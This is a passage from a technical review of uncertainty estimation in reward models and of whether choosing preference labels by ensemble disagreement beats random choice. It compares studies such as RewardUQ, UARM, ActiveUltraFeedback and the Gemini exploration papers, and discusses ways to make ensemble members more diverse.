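Suppose 100 training pairs differ by one unit in relevance alone, 4 pairs differ by one unit in formality alone, and λ is 0.01. The weights on relevance and formality then have variances of about 0.01 and 0.25, as in the earlier example. The weight on a feature that never varied has a variance of 100. With this formula, uncertainty therefore falls as labels accumulate and stays high for unfamiliar features, neither of which happens with dropout.

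Strictly, each pair in the sum should be weighted by q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability, because a label on a near-certain pair adds little information. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting these weights so that H is easy to update as new labels arrive. The weights never exceed 0.25, so omitting them makes the variance at least four times too small wherever the data outweigh the prior.

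Without these weights, the uncertainty doesn't depend on the labels, so reversing every label in the training set would leave H unchanged. The formula measures how unfamiliar a response's backbone features are. Thousands of training pairs that differ in length would make the uncertainty about length small, even if the labels wrongly favored longer responses. Like the head ensemble, the formula can't detect a quality missing from the features.

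### The comparison in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* compares these three methods with Monte Carlo dropout. Its dropout model uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without adding a reward head. The implied reward of a response is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model. The researchers placed a dropout layer just before the model's output layer and ran the model with 20 random dropout masks. They did not test dropout in an ordinary reward model, so DPO could be partly responsible for a weak or strong result.

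The backbones were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA ensemble and dropout need more computation, so the researchers ran them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 training pairs. They then also trained it on a Skywork dataset with 77,000 pairs and a dataset for the Tulu 3 model with 273,000. All tests used RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

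The metrics combine accuracy with confidence. As explained earlier, a prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. With W for overall accuracy, the ranking score is

CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

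where CT and CF are the two rates. The researchers also measured calibration, both of the predicted probabilities and of the bounds implied by the intervals. A bound counts as wrong when it lies on the wrong side of the observed frequency, for example when the lower bound averages 0.7 in a group of pairs where that response was the better one only 60% of the time.

The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when the training set was UltraFeedback. The backbone's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Accuracy and the confident-true rate were consistently higher with the Skywork models than with plain Qwen3, and the gain was especially large for the Bayesian head. With plain Qwen3, the LoRA ensemble and dropout did better than the two methods that freeze the backbone.

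That pattern makes sense, because a head on frozen features can be only as good as those features. But the Bayesian head's uncertainty estimate accounts only for the pairs used to train the head. When the backbone comes from a reward model, the estimate misses any mistake the backbone learned from the earlier 26 million pairs, because that mistake is already in the features.

The methods differed little in calibration. The average gap between predicted and observed probabilities was generally below 0.10, and the error in the bounds was below 0.04. For two representative Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, the error in the bounds was below 0.01. The main exception was the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, where the error rose sharply, possibly because of overfitting. Smaller models gave more probabilities near 0.5. Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which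 *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in the larger models.

Dropout might have done better at a higher rate. The researchers tried only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and 0.1 worked best for four of the six backbones.

### How much the ranking score reveals about uncertainty

A model can get a high ranking score without giving a useful estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs and counts as confident when its intervals for the two responses don't overlap. If this happens on half of its correct predictions and a quarter of its wrong ones, the confident-true rate is 40% and the confident-false rate is 5%. The model is then right on 89% of the pairs where it is confident, so its intervals are informative, and its ranking score is 0.34. If every interval shrinks to zero width, every prediction counts as confident and the ranking score rises to 0.40, even though the intervals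 no longer indicate which predictions to doubt.

Accuracy also has a large effect on the score. With zero-width intervals, raising accuracy from 80% to 85% raises the score from 0.40 to 0.50. Part of the Skywork models' advantage may therefore come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates, although *RewardUQ* finds that they also had a better balance between confident successes and confident errors.

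The calibration test does little to rule out intervals that are too narrow. When the intervals have zero width, the error in their bounds is exactly half the ordinary calibration error, because the test includes every pair in both orders. For example, a model with an ordinary calibration error of 0.02 would have a bound error of 0.01.

The intervals also extended two standard deviations on each side for the head ensemble and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. The standard deviations were calculated differently, so this doesn't prove that the Bayesian head had an unfair advantage, but its lead could still depend on the chosen widths. Ranking the pairs from most to least uncertain and checking whether the errors came first would avoid this problem.

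The intervals can also be too wide, because each one describes a single response. Suppose two summaries both have a formality of 4, but their relevance scores are 5 and 3. With the earlier variances of 0.01 for relevance and 0.25 for formality, the Bayesian head gives them standard deviations of about 2.06 and 2.02, almost all of it from formality. If relevance has a weight of 1, the margin between the summaries is 2, so intervals of half a standard deviation each way overlap slightly and the pair counts as uncertain. But formality cancels in the comparison, and the standard deviation of the margin is only 0.2. This is another form of the additive constant problem, and centring the scores doesn't fully remove it.

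*RewardUQ* does not use its estimates to choose labels or to train a language model. The researchers left these uses out to avoid the complications of reinforcement learning. They also didn't include an ensemble of fully fine-tuned models or one with separately pretrained backbones, so the comparison can't show how much a developer loses by choosing a method that needs less compute. The metrics either score each prediction as right or wrong or compare averages over groups of pairs. None of them measures the error in each pair's probability, as Gleave and Irving's oracle test did.

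### Dropout against ensembles on ratings

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested dropout and deep ensembles against their own method, UARM. Instead of preference pairs, they used ratings of single responses for helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall score in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. All the methods started from the same Llama 3 reward model.

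UARM predicts several quantiles of the rating, such as the value that the rating has a 10% chance of falling below. Its score for a response is the median, and its uncertainty is the width of an interval built from neighboring quantiles. The researchers held back 20% of the training data and used it to set the interval so that it covers about 90% of ratings. This procedure, called conformal prediction, guarantees that coverage on average if new responses resemble the held-back ones.

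For each method, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty. They then measured the squared error of the predicted ratings and R², the share of the variance in ratings that the predictions explain. For comparison, they also chose half of the responses at random. R² is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the ratings, so the variance in each half can be calculated from the other two figures.

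| Dataset | Method | R² | Squared error | Variance of ratings in the chosen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Random half | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0.95 |
| HelpSteer | Dropout | 0.369 | 0.437 | 0.69 |
| HelpSteer | Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.433 | 0.72 |
| HelpSteer | UARM | 0.543 | 0.387 | 0.85 |
| UltraFeedback | Random half | 0.563 | 1.481 | 3.39 |
| UltraFeedback | Dropout | 0.607 | 0.949 | 2.41 |
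| UltraFeedback | Deep ensemble | 0.632 | 0.473 | 1.29 |
| UltraFeedback | UARM | 0.794 | 0.383 | 1.86 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Random half | 0.850 | 0.173 | 1.15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Dropout | 0.863 | 0.073 | 0.53 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Deep ensemble | 0.881 | 0.110 | 0.92 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | UARM | 0.985 | 0.013 | 0.87 |

Neither dropout nor the ensemble is clearly better. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble had half the squared error of dropout, but the ratings in the half of the responses it chose also varied about half as much, and the two methods had similar R². On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropout had both lower error and lower R². A method can reduce its squared error by choosing responses with similar ratings. For example, guessing the average rating every time in the ensemble's half of UltraFeedback would give an error of 1.29, lower than the reward model's error on a random half.

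This effect alone does not explain UARM's lead. UARM had both the lowest squared error and the highest R² of all the methods on all three datasets, whereas a half with similar ratings tends to lower both squared error and R². The size of the lead depends on the measure. On UltraFeedback, deep evidential regression, another method in the comparison, had an R² of 0.663, but its squared error of 0.403 was only 5% above UARM's. If the ratings in its half had varied as much as those in UARM's, the same error would have given an R² of 0.78, close to UARM's 0.794.

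Pan and colleagues also report the average absolute error, which favors UARM because UARM predicts the median, the value that minimizes this error. On HelpSteer, UARM's absolute error was 17% lower than the ensemble's, and its squared error was 11% lower.

A bigger question is whether UARM estimates uncertainty better or just predicts better. Each method trained its own predictor, and an accurate predictor would do well even on a randomly chosen half of the responses. The researchers could separate the two by having every method rank the same set of predictions. They could also vary the cutoff, since the method that is best at choosing half of the responses may not be best at finding the worst tenth.

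The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking, but all of its experiments use fixed datasets, with no reinforcement learning. The proposed training method gives less influence to responses with wide intervals. It calculates the standard deviation of the noise by dividing the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645. Under a normal distribution, that interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so the calculated noise variance is four times too large. Training would also move responses away from the held-back data, so the coverage guarantee would no longer apply.

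UARM's intervals measure a different quantity from an ensemble's disagreement. If half of the raters give a controversial reply 2 out of 10 and the other half give it 8, a good model of the ratings should have a wide interval there, however many labels it has learned from. A wide interval could be a reason to trust the score less during training. But using the intervals to choose what to label next would lead labelers back to cases where the noise is in the ratings themselves. Gleave and Irving suspected this failure when they chose the least confident predictions for labeling.

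## Does choosing preference labels by this uncertainty beat choosing at random?

In 2022, Gleave and Irving found no selection rule that beat random choice. Later studies reported results ranging from a tenfold reduction in the labels needed to no reduction. Gleave and Irving's rules chose among existing pairs of summaries, whereas most later studies generate many responses to each prompt and choose two for a labeler to compare. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs and 100 make 4,950, so a rule has many more pairs to choose from for each label.

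### Choosing two responses out of many

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported a tenfold reduction in the preference labels needed when using an epistemic neural network. Such a network takes an extra input, and each value of that input gives a different reward function. The spread of scores across those values represents epistemic uncertainty. In this study the extra input only selected one of ten small heads on a frozen backbone (Gemini Nano, a small Google language model), so the network was a head ensemble.

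Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the researchers compared four ways of picking two of them:

- Passive choice takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration uses one reward model with no uncertainty estimate and favors responses with high scores.
- Infomax takes the pair on which the heads' probabilities vary most, like the variance rule that Gleave and Irving tested.
- Double Thompson sampling draws a head at random and takes the response it scores highest, then draws more heads until one has a different favorite. After 30 failed draws, it takes the second response at random.

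A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro supplied the labels, with realistic noise. Two labels for the same pair agreed about 62% of the time on average, which is what a fixed preference of about 75% to 25% would produce.

Each trained reward model then chose the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and the simulated labeler compared its choice with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling did best, needing roughly a tenth as many labels to reach the win rate that passive choice reached with 30,000. Infomax used the same kind of ensemble, but it fell far behind after doing very well early on.

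The researchers suggest that infomax uses labels on any uncertain comparison, even one between two bad responses. A reward model used only to pick the best of 100 responses doesn't need to rank two bad ones correctly.

Like double Thompson sampling, Boltzmann exploration concentrates on promising responses, and it was the best rule tested that ignores uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling beat it by a wide margin, which is good evidence that the disagreement between the heads helped. Ten heads may also score responses better than one, regardless of their disagreement, but infomax also used ten heads and did not perform as well. It is less certain how many labels double Thompson sampling saves, because each update used only the latest 3,200 labels, which may have kept passive choice from making full use of its 30,000.

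Dwaracherla and colleagues also checked the uncertainty estimates more directly with a joint loss, which scores the probability a model gives to several labels together rather than one at a time. This can distinguish a model that knows labelers are evenly split from one that doesn't know which response they prefer. Suppose two heads give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that A is better, while a single model gives 0.5. The heads average 0.5, so the two predictions are the same for one label. For two labels on the same pair, the single model gives each of the four outcomes 0.25, while the heads give 0.41 to A winning twice, 0.41 to B winning twice and 0.09 to each mixed outcome. If labelers choose A 90% of the time, the average joint loss is 1.16 for the heads and 1.39 for the single model, where lower is better.

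After 40,000 labels, the ensemble and the single model had similar ordinary losses, but the ensemble had a much lower joint loss, so its disagreement was informative. This comparison is a weak test because the single model has no epistemic uncertainty. It also doesn't measure how closely disagreement followed error from pair to pair.

Double Thompson sampling has another advantage, which doesn't depend on disagreement between the heads. When all ten heads score the same response highest, the rule compares that response with a randomly chosen one. The labeler can therefore still see a response that every head overrates, and the label may contradict them all. Infomax would tend to skip such a pair because the heads agree about it.

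### A tenfold saving from infomax

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) later reported a more than tenfold saving with infomax itself. The system trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the labels arrived. The current model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 heads picked the pair with the largest variance. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the label. Each head combined a trained network with a fixed random one, which helps the heads keep disagreeing where labels are scarce. A separate head updated the backbone with every batch, so the backbone was not frozen.

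With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched a standard one that used 200,000, but the two differed in more than how they chose pairs. The new system collected labels on responses from the model as it improved, while the standard one collected all its labels on responses from the original model. The new system also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which stopped the sharp drops in performance that the researchers saw in earlier online methods.

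A third system, which had both of these features but picked two of the 16 responses at random, is a better control for the effect of uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and uncertainty each gave large gains, and the tenfold figure combines them. Their projection of a thousandfold saving at a million labels extends fitted curves far beyond the 200,000 prompts they trained on.

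Some of infomax's advantage may come from avoiding near-duplicates. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." This example used the ensemble's initial weights, before any training on labels. Heads with random weights tend to disagree most about pairs of responses with very different features, so at that stage the variance measures how much the backbone's features differ between the two responses and contains no information about which one people prefer.

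Picking two of a model's 16 responses at random can easily produce a nearly identical pair, and the label on such a pair is close to random. Picking the two most dissimilar responses might give part of the same gain without an ensemble.

In both Gemini studies, the simulated labeler also judged the final responses, so a system that learned to exploit its quirks would appear to have improved. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), which also used simulated preferences, reports that Thompson sampling outperformed other recent active exploration methods on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

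### Nine ways of choosing a pair

Infomax did much worse in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine ways of choosing a pair of responses. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. An ensemble of 20 heads on the frozen backbone of a Skywork reward model, built with the code from *RewardUQ*, estimated a mean score and a standard deviation for each response. Each method chose one pair per prompt, and a large Qwen model labeled the pairs in most cases.

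The researchers then used the chosen pairs to train a language model with DPO, and measured its average gain on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. They also trained a reward model on these pairs and measured its gain on RewardBench 2, a set of tests for reward models. They counted a difference in gain as significant if it was at least 0.008 for the language model or 0.02 for the reward model.

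In the table, the quality gap is the difference between the average scores of the preferred and rejected responses, which the Qwen model rated from 1 to 5.

| Method | Pair it selects | Quality gap | Gain on the four benchmarks | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
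| Infomax | The pair with the widest interval for its probability | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | One response that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
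| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, as rated by the labeler | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen model | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With the UltraFeedback prompts, infomax, the only method that selects by uncertainty alone, gave about a third of random choice's gain on the four benchmarks. It also did worse than random choice on those benchmarks with three other collections of prompts. On RewardBench 2, infomax led by 0.019 with the UltraFeedback prompts, just short of statistical significance. It was slightly ahead with two of the other collections but well behind with the largest (0.306 against 0.360). Averaged over all four collections, infomax and random choice were almost equal, at 0.287 and 0.283.

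Double Thompson sampling, which performed best in the first Gemini study, did worse than random choice on both measures in the newer study. The Gemini Nano study used the labels to help a reward model find the best of 100 responses, so comparing strong candidates was useful. But the newer study used them to train a separate model with DPO, which learns little from comparisons between two excellent answers.

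Across the nine methods, the gains on the four benchmarks mostly follow the quality gap, with a rank correlation of about 0.82. Infomax had a small gap and the weakest preferred responses, which scored 3.67 on average, compared with 4.52 for random choice. Melikidze and colleagues found that Infomax favored small, older models whose quality is erratic. DPO therefore trained the new model towards the better of two mediocre answers.

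The formulas show how the same estimates lead to opposite choices. Let Δ be the difference between the mean scores of A and B, and let u = β(σ_A + σ_B), where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of their scores and β sets the width of the intervals. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest

sigmoid(Δ + u)

and infomax picks the pair with the largest

sigmoid(Δ + u) − sigmoid(Δ − u)

Suppose one pair has Δ = 4 and u = 0.5, and another has Δ = 0 and u = 1. DeltaUCB scores them 0.99 and 0.73 and picks the first, while Infomax scores them 0.02 and 0.46 and picks the second.

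This version of infomax also adds the standard deviations of the two responses' separate scores. Like the intervals in *RewardUQ*, it therefore counts disagreement among the heads that cancels when the responses are compared. The Gemini studies avoided this problem by computing the variance of each pair's probability across the heads. The weak result in *ActiveUltraFeedback* may therefore come partly from how the rule combined the heads' scores.

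### Do the large gains need the uncertainty?

DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) and DeltaUCB gained more than twice as much as random choice on the four benchmarks. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules produced a better model than 60,000 random pairs. Both rules use the ensemble's standard deviations, but these results don't prove that the standard deviations helped.

If β is zero, DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest predicted gap, and DRTS picks the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores. Comparing these simpler rules with the originals would show what the uncertainty adds. Melikidze and colleagues tuned β for each rule but tried only the values 1 and 2. The predictions alone may have been enough to choose good pairs, since the backbone came from a reward model already trained on millions of preference pairs, and the candidate responses came from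 models that ranged from very weak to very strong.

MaxMin, which needs no ensemble, did about as well as DRTS and DeltaUCB. Its average gains over the four collections of prompts were 0.12 on the benchmarks and 0.33 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.11 and 0.31 for DRTS and 0.11 and 0.32 for DeltaUCB. So a large quality gap between the paired responses is enough to produce gains of this size. MaxMin isn't a practical substitute, though, because the labeler must rate all 30 responses to find the best and worst, while DRTS and DeltaUCB need ratings for only two.

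DeltaQwen treated responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as better than those from one with 0.6 billion, without using an ensemble or a labeler. This gave the largest benchmark gain, so DPO could benefit from large gaps in response quality without any estimate of uncertainty. A reward model trained on the same pairs did poorly, which the researchers attribute to the pairs' lack of variety. The randomness in DRTS may help by adding variety, but if so, random noise of a similar size might work just as well.

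The advantage over random choice is also less certain for reward models than the table suggests. When the researchers repeated the tests of their two rules with five random seeds, DRTS gained an average of 0.114 on the benchmarks and 0.277 on RewardBench 2, while DeltaUCB gained 0.101 and 0.282. The benchmark gains were still more than double the 0.046 from random choice, but the RewardBench 2 gains were about the same as random choice's single result of 0.278. The researchers had tuned the ensemble separately for the two measures. If the repeated runs used the same settings for both, that could explain part of the drop.

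The benefit on the four benchmarks also depends on the training method. With IPO, an alternative to DPO, random choice gained 0.123 from the full dataset and DRTS gained 0.158. With SimPO, another alternative, the gains were 0.166 and 0.181. DeltaUCB was close to random choice with both methods. Infomax gained only 0.013 with SimPO and made the model much worse with IPO.

### Choosing prompts and ready-made pairs

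*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) returns to the question of which prompts or existing pairs to label. It notes that earlier attempts to use Bayesian active learning for preferences had performed worse than expected. Its rule favors points with high epistemic uncertainty and tries to spread the chosen prompts as widely as possible over the language model's feature space. On two datasets of human preferences, the rule needed 33% to 68% fewer labels, and it did better than earlier Bayesian rules that include some randomness.

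Variety matters because uncertain examples are often uncertain for the same reason. Suppose the margin on one kind of prompt has a variance of 1, and an ensemble selects 64 such prompts at once. For predictions near 0.5, each label adds about 0.25 to the inverse of the variance. The first label lowers the variance from 1 to 0.8, but the 64th lowers it by less than 0.001. Ranking the prompts by their initial uncertainty treats all 64 labels as equally valuable. Choosing more varied prompts avoids this redundancy, so some of the reduction in labels that Melo and colleagues report may come from variety rather than the uncertainty estimate.

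*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) treats the task as a dueling bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. One version collects comparisons of the model's own responses during training, and another selects from existing preference data. With a small label budget, the methods improved performance over the baselines by more than 13%. They also did better at avoiding false answers to questions based on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Because these gains were measured at a fixed budget, they can't be converted directly into a number of labels saved.

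Theory gives a reason to expect some benefit from choosing prompts actively. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the language model its active method produces and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels. Choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a gap that stays constant as T grows.

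Random choice can fail this badly when very few prompts are informative. If only one prompt in 10,000 reveals which of two behaviors people prefer, a random sample of 1,000 will leave it out about 90% of the time. The benefit in practice depends on how unevenly the useful information is spread across real prompts, which can't be determined from a proof of this kind.

### Random choice against entropy and margins

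*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection over random selection during online DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons of its own latest responses. The active selection rule first picks the prompts on which the language model's responses have the highest entropy, then the response pairs with the largest reward margin according to DPO's implied reward. The paper tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using several other models as judges. Active selection also made each cycle of choosing labels and updating the model take about 20 times as long.

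The study is evidence that random choice is a strong baseline, but it doesn't test whether an ensemble's disagreement is useful. The entropy of the responses measures how varied a model's answers might be. A request for a short poem has high entropy even if the model can predict exactly what kind of poem people like. The reward margin then favors pairs on which the model is already confident, which is almost the opposite of choosing by uncertainty.

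Active selection did help in one case, when Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness. With random selection, some runs badly damaged the model's general abilities. Benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another, and the results varied widely between seeds. With active selection, the average changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The effect was much smaller for the stronger models. They also found that a model could win over 90% of comparisons according to a weak judge while its benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10%. A win rate from the judge that supplied the labels is therefore weak evidence of progress.

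Similar rules did better on school mathematics. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with random choice and three rules based on entropy or preference certainty. One base model solved 23.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions. After four rounds of labeling and training, accuracy was 34.6% with random choice and 39.4% with a rule that combined entropy and certainty. The combined rule reached 35.9% after three rounds, more than random choice reached after four. On the harder MATH problems, however, random choice was slightly ahead of all three rules after the first round.

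| Study | What the researchers chose | Basis for the choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Two of 100 responses | Double Thompson sampling with 10 heads | About a tenth of the labels needed by passive choice |
| Asghari and colleagues | Two of 16 responses | Variance across 100 heads | Fewer than 20,000 labels matched 200,000, partly because of online training |
| *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* | Comparisons during online training | Thompson sampling | Better than other recent active methods |
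| Melikidze and colleagues, infomax | Two of 30 responses | Width of intervals from 20 heads | Worse than random on four benchmarks, level on RewardBench 2 |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DRTS and DeltaUCB | Two of 30 responses | Predicted gap and intervals from 20 heads | More than twice the gain of random on four benchmarks with DPO |
| Melo and colleagues | Examples from human preference datasets | Epistemic uncertainty and variety of prompts | 33% to 68% fewer labels |
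| *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* | The model's own responses or existing data | Dueling bandit method | Over 13% better than baselines on a small budget |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts, then pairs | Response entropy, then reward margin | No consistent gain over random |
| Xu and colleagues, baselines | Pairs for mathematics problems | Entropy and preference certainty | 39.4% against 34.6% for random on GSM8K |

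### Three causes of failure

Any of the three causes that Gleave and Irving considered could explain a failure to beat random choice: poor uncertainty estimates, an unsuitable rule, or a pool of about equally informative pairs. A rough calculation shows why a disappointing result can't identify the cause. Suppose a rule picks the top-ranked of 16 candidates, and the usefulness of their labels follows a normal distribution. Compared with a random label, the chosen one is then worth about

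1 + 1.77 × ρ × v

where ρ is the correlation between the rule's ranking and the true usefulness, and v is the standard deviation of the usefulness divided by its mean. Poor estimates and an unsuitable rule both lower ρ, while a uniform pool lowers v. With ρ = 0.4 and v = 0.2, each label is worth 14% more than a random one. With ρ = 0.8 and v = 0.1, it is also worth 14% more, although the ranking is twice as good.

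Separating the three causes requires varying one while holding the other two fixed. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues both varied the selection rule, and in each study different rules gave very different results with the same kind of ensemble and the same source of responses. Infomax's failure therefore doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates were bad. A uniform pool can't explain it either, because other rules found much better pairs among the same candidates.

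Melikidze and colleagues also varied the pool of models that supplied responses, while always using DRTS. The average benchmark gain was 0.112 with all 30 models but only 0.017 with the 15 largest, which is less than the gain from random choice with the full pool. It was 0.073 with the 15 smallest models and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest. A good selection rule thus achieves little when all the responses are strong. They did not test random choice on the smaller pools, so its gains there could have been just as low.

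A uniform pool might also explain why Oh and colleagues, who drew all their candidates from a single model, found no benefit. They suggest that responses from the current model are already so informative that choosing among them at random is enough. But Asghari and colleagues also used responses from the current model and still found a benefit from choosing by variance, so such a pool need not be uniform. The two studies used different selection rules, uncertainty estimates and training methods, any of which could explain their different results.

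None of these experiments isolates the quality of the uncertainty estimates. To do that, an experiment would have to keep the selection rule and pool fixed while varying the estimator, for example by comparing a head ensemble with an ensemble of separately pretrained backbones. The closest test compares double Thompson sampling with Boltzmann exploration, but it changes both the rule and the estimator.

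The success of double Thompson sampling shows that ensemble members can share a backbone and still disagree usefully. A rule for choosing which pairs to label can reduce the number of labels needed by finding errors on which the heads differ, even if it misses errors they all share. As with Gleave and Irving's oracle, the simulated labelers may have failed to expose some of the shared errors, because they and the reward models trained on their labels came from the same company's models.

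## How can the members be made more diverse?

It is easy to make the members of an ensemble disagree, since adding random numbers to their scores would do it. The difficulty is to add disagreement without making the members worse by as much. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, expressed this trade-off in a formula now called the ambiguity decomposition:

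squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − disagreement

Here disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions around their average. The formula rearranges the one that introduced shared error.

Suppose the true value is 1 and two members predict 0.6 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average prediction is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. The difference between 0.10 and 0.09 is the members' disagreement, 0.01. The other rows of the table show three ways of moving the members' predictions further apart.

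| Members | Average prediction | Average squared error of members | Disagreement | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.6, 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Disagreement rises to 0.04 in all three cases, but only members at 0.6 and 1.0 give a better average. Members at 0.5 and 0.9 could still help in choosing which pairs to label, because the average is no worse and the pair looks more uncertain. They help only if disagreement rises more on pairs the ensemble gets wrong than on pairs it gets right, because quadrupling the variance on every pair would leave the ranking of pairs by uncertainty unchanged.

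The formula also shows that the members' average squared error can't be smaller than their disagreement. Large disagreement therefore guarantees that some members are wrong, but as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, members can also agree closely and still be wrong. They tested active learning by training five small networks on a square wave. For each new example, they drew 800 random inputs and chose the one on which the networks disagreed most. This worked significantly better than random choice, but the labels were exact and the networks had no pretrained backbone.

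*Ex Uno Pluria* (Nam and Lee, 2024) made ensembles from a single image classifier without further training. Each member was a copy of the classifier with every weight rounded up or down at random to one of a few permitted values, with the nearer value more likely. Using fewer bits per weight puts the permitted values further apart, so the members differ more.

| Bits per weight | Average loss of members | Disagreement | Loss of the ensemble |
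|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (original model) | 0.488 | none | 0.488 |
| 6 | 0.492 | 0.007 | 0.485 |
| 5 | 0.507 | 0.026 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 0.643 | 0.129 | 0.514 |

Going from 5 bits to 4 raised disagreement by 0.103 but also raised the members' loss by 0.136, so the ensemble was worse than the original model. Another weakness is that the spacing of the permitted values, like a fixed dropout rate, doesn't depend on how many labels the model has learned from.

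*The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* shows that the decomposition underlies negative correlation learning, a training method in which each member's loss is its own squared error minus a multiple of its squared distance from the members' average prediction. If the multiple is 1, the members' average loss equals the squared error of the average prediction. Members that predict 0 and 1.4 then have the same average loss as members that predict 0.6 and 0.8, because both pairs average 0.7, so training no longer controls how far apart the members are.

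### When forcing disagreement makes an ensemble worse

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalized disagreement. They used four versions of this term, including the variance between members and the mutual information.

Rewarding disagreement among members improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. With large networks, it made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Penalizing disagreement left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles about as good or better. On ImageNet, three large networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.2% with a strong one.

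Abe and colleagues attribute the harm from added disagreement to the large networks' confidence. If two members both give the right answer a probability of 0.98, they can't move far apart unless one of them becomes less confident. Lowering one to 0.80 brings the average down to 0.89. Two members at 0.6 have more room, since they can move to 0.4 and 0.8 without changing the average. Large classifiers are confident and right on most images, so most of the added disagreement makes their average prediction worse.

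Most of the images that the ensembles disagreed about after this training were ones an ordinary ensemble would already have classified correctly. In active learning, selecting examples by this disagreement would send labelers many that the model already handles well.

Forced disagreement may harm reward models less than it harms large image classifiers. Gleave and Irving's middle-sized model agreed with labelers on only about 62% of pairs, so it can't have been both confident and right on most of them. In that respect it resembles the small networks, which benefited. Abe and colleagues also found that large ensembles could benefit in regression, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. But they did not test reward models, so neither comparison shows whether forced disagreement would help reward models.

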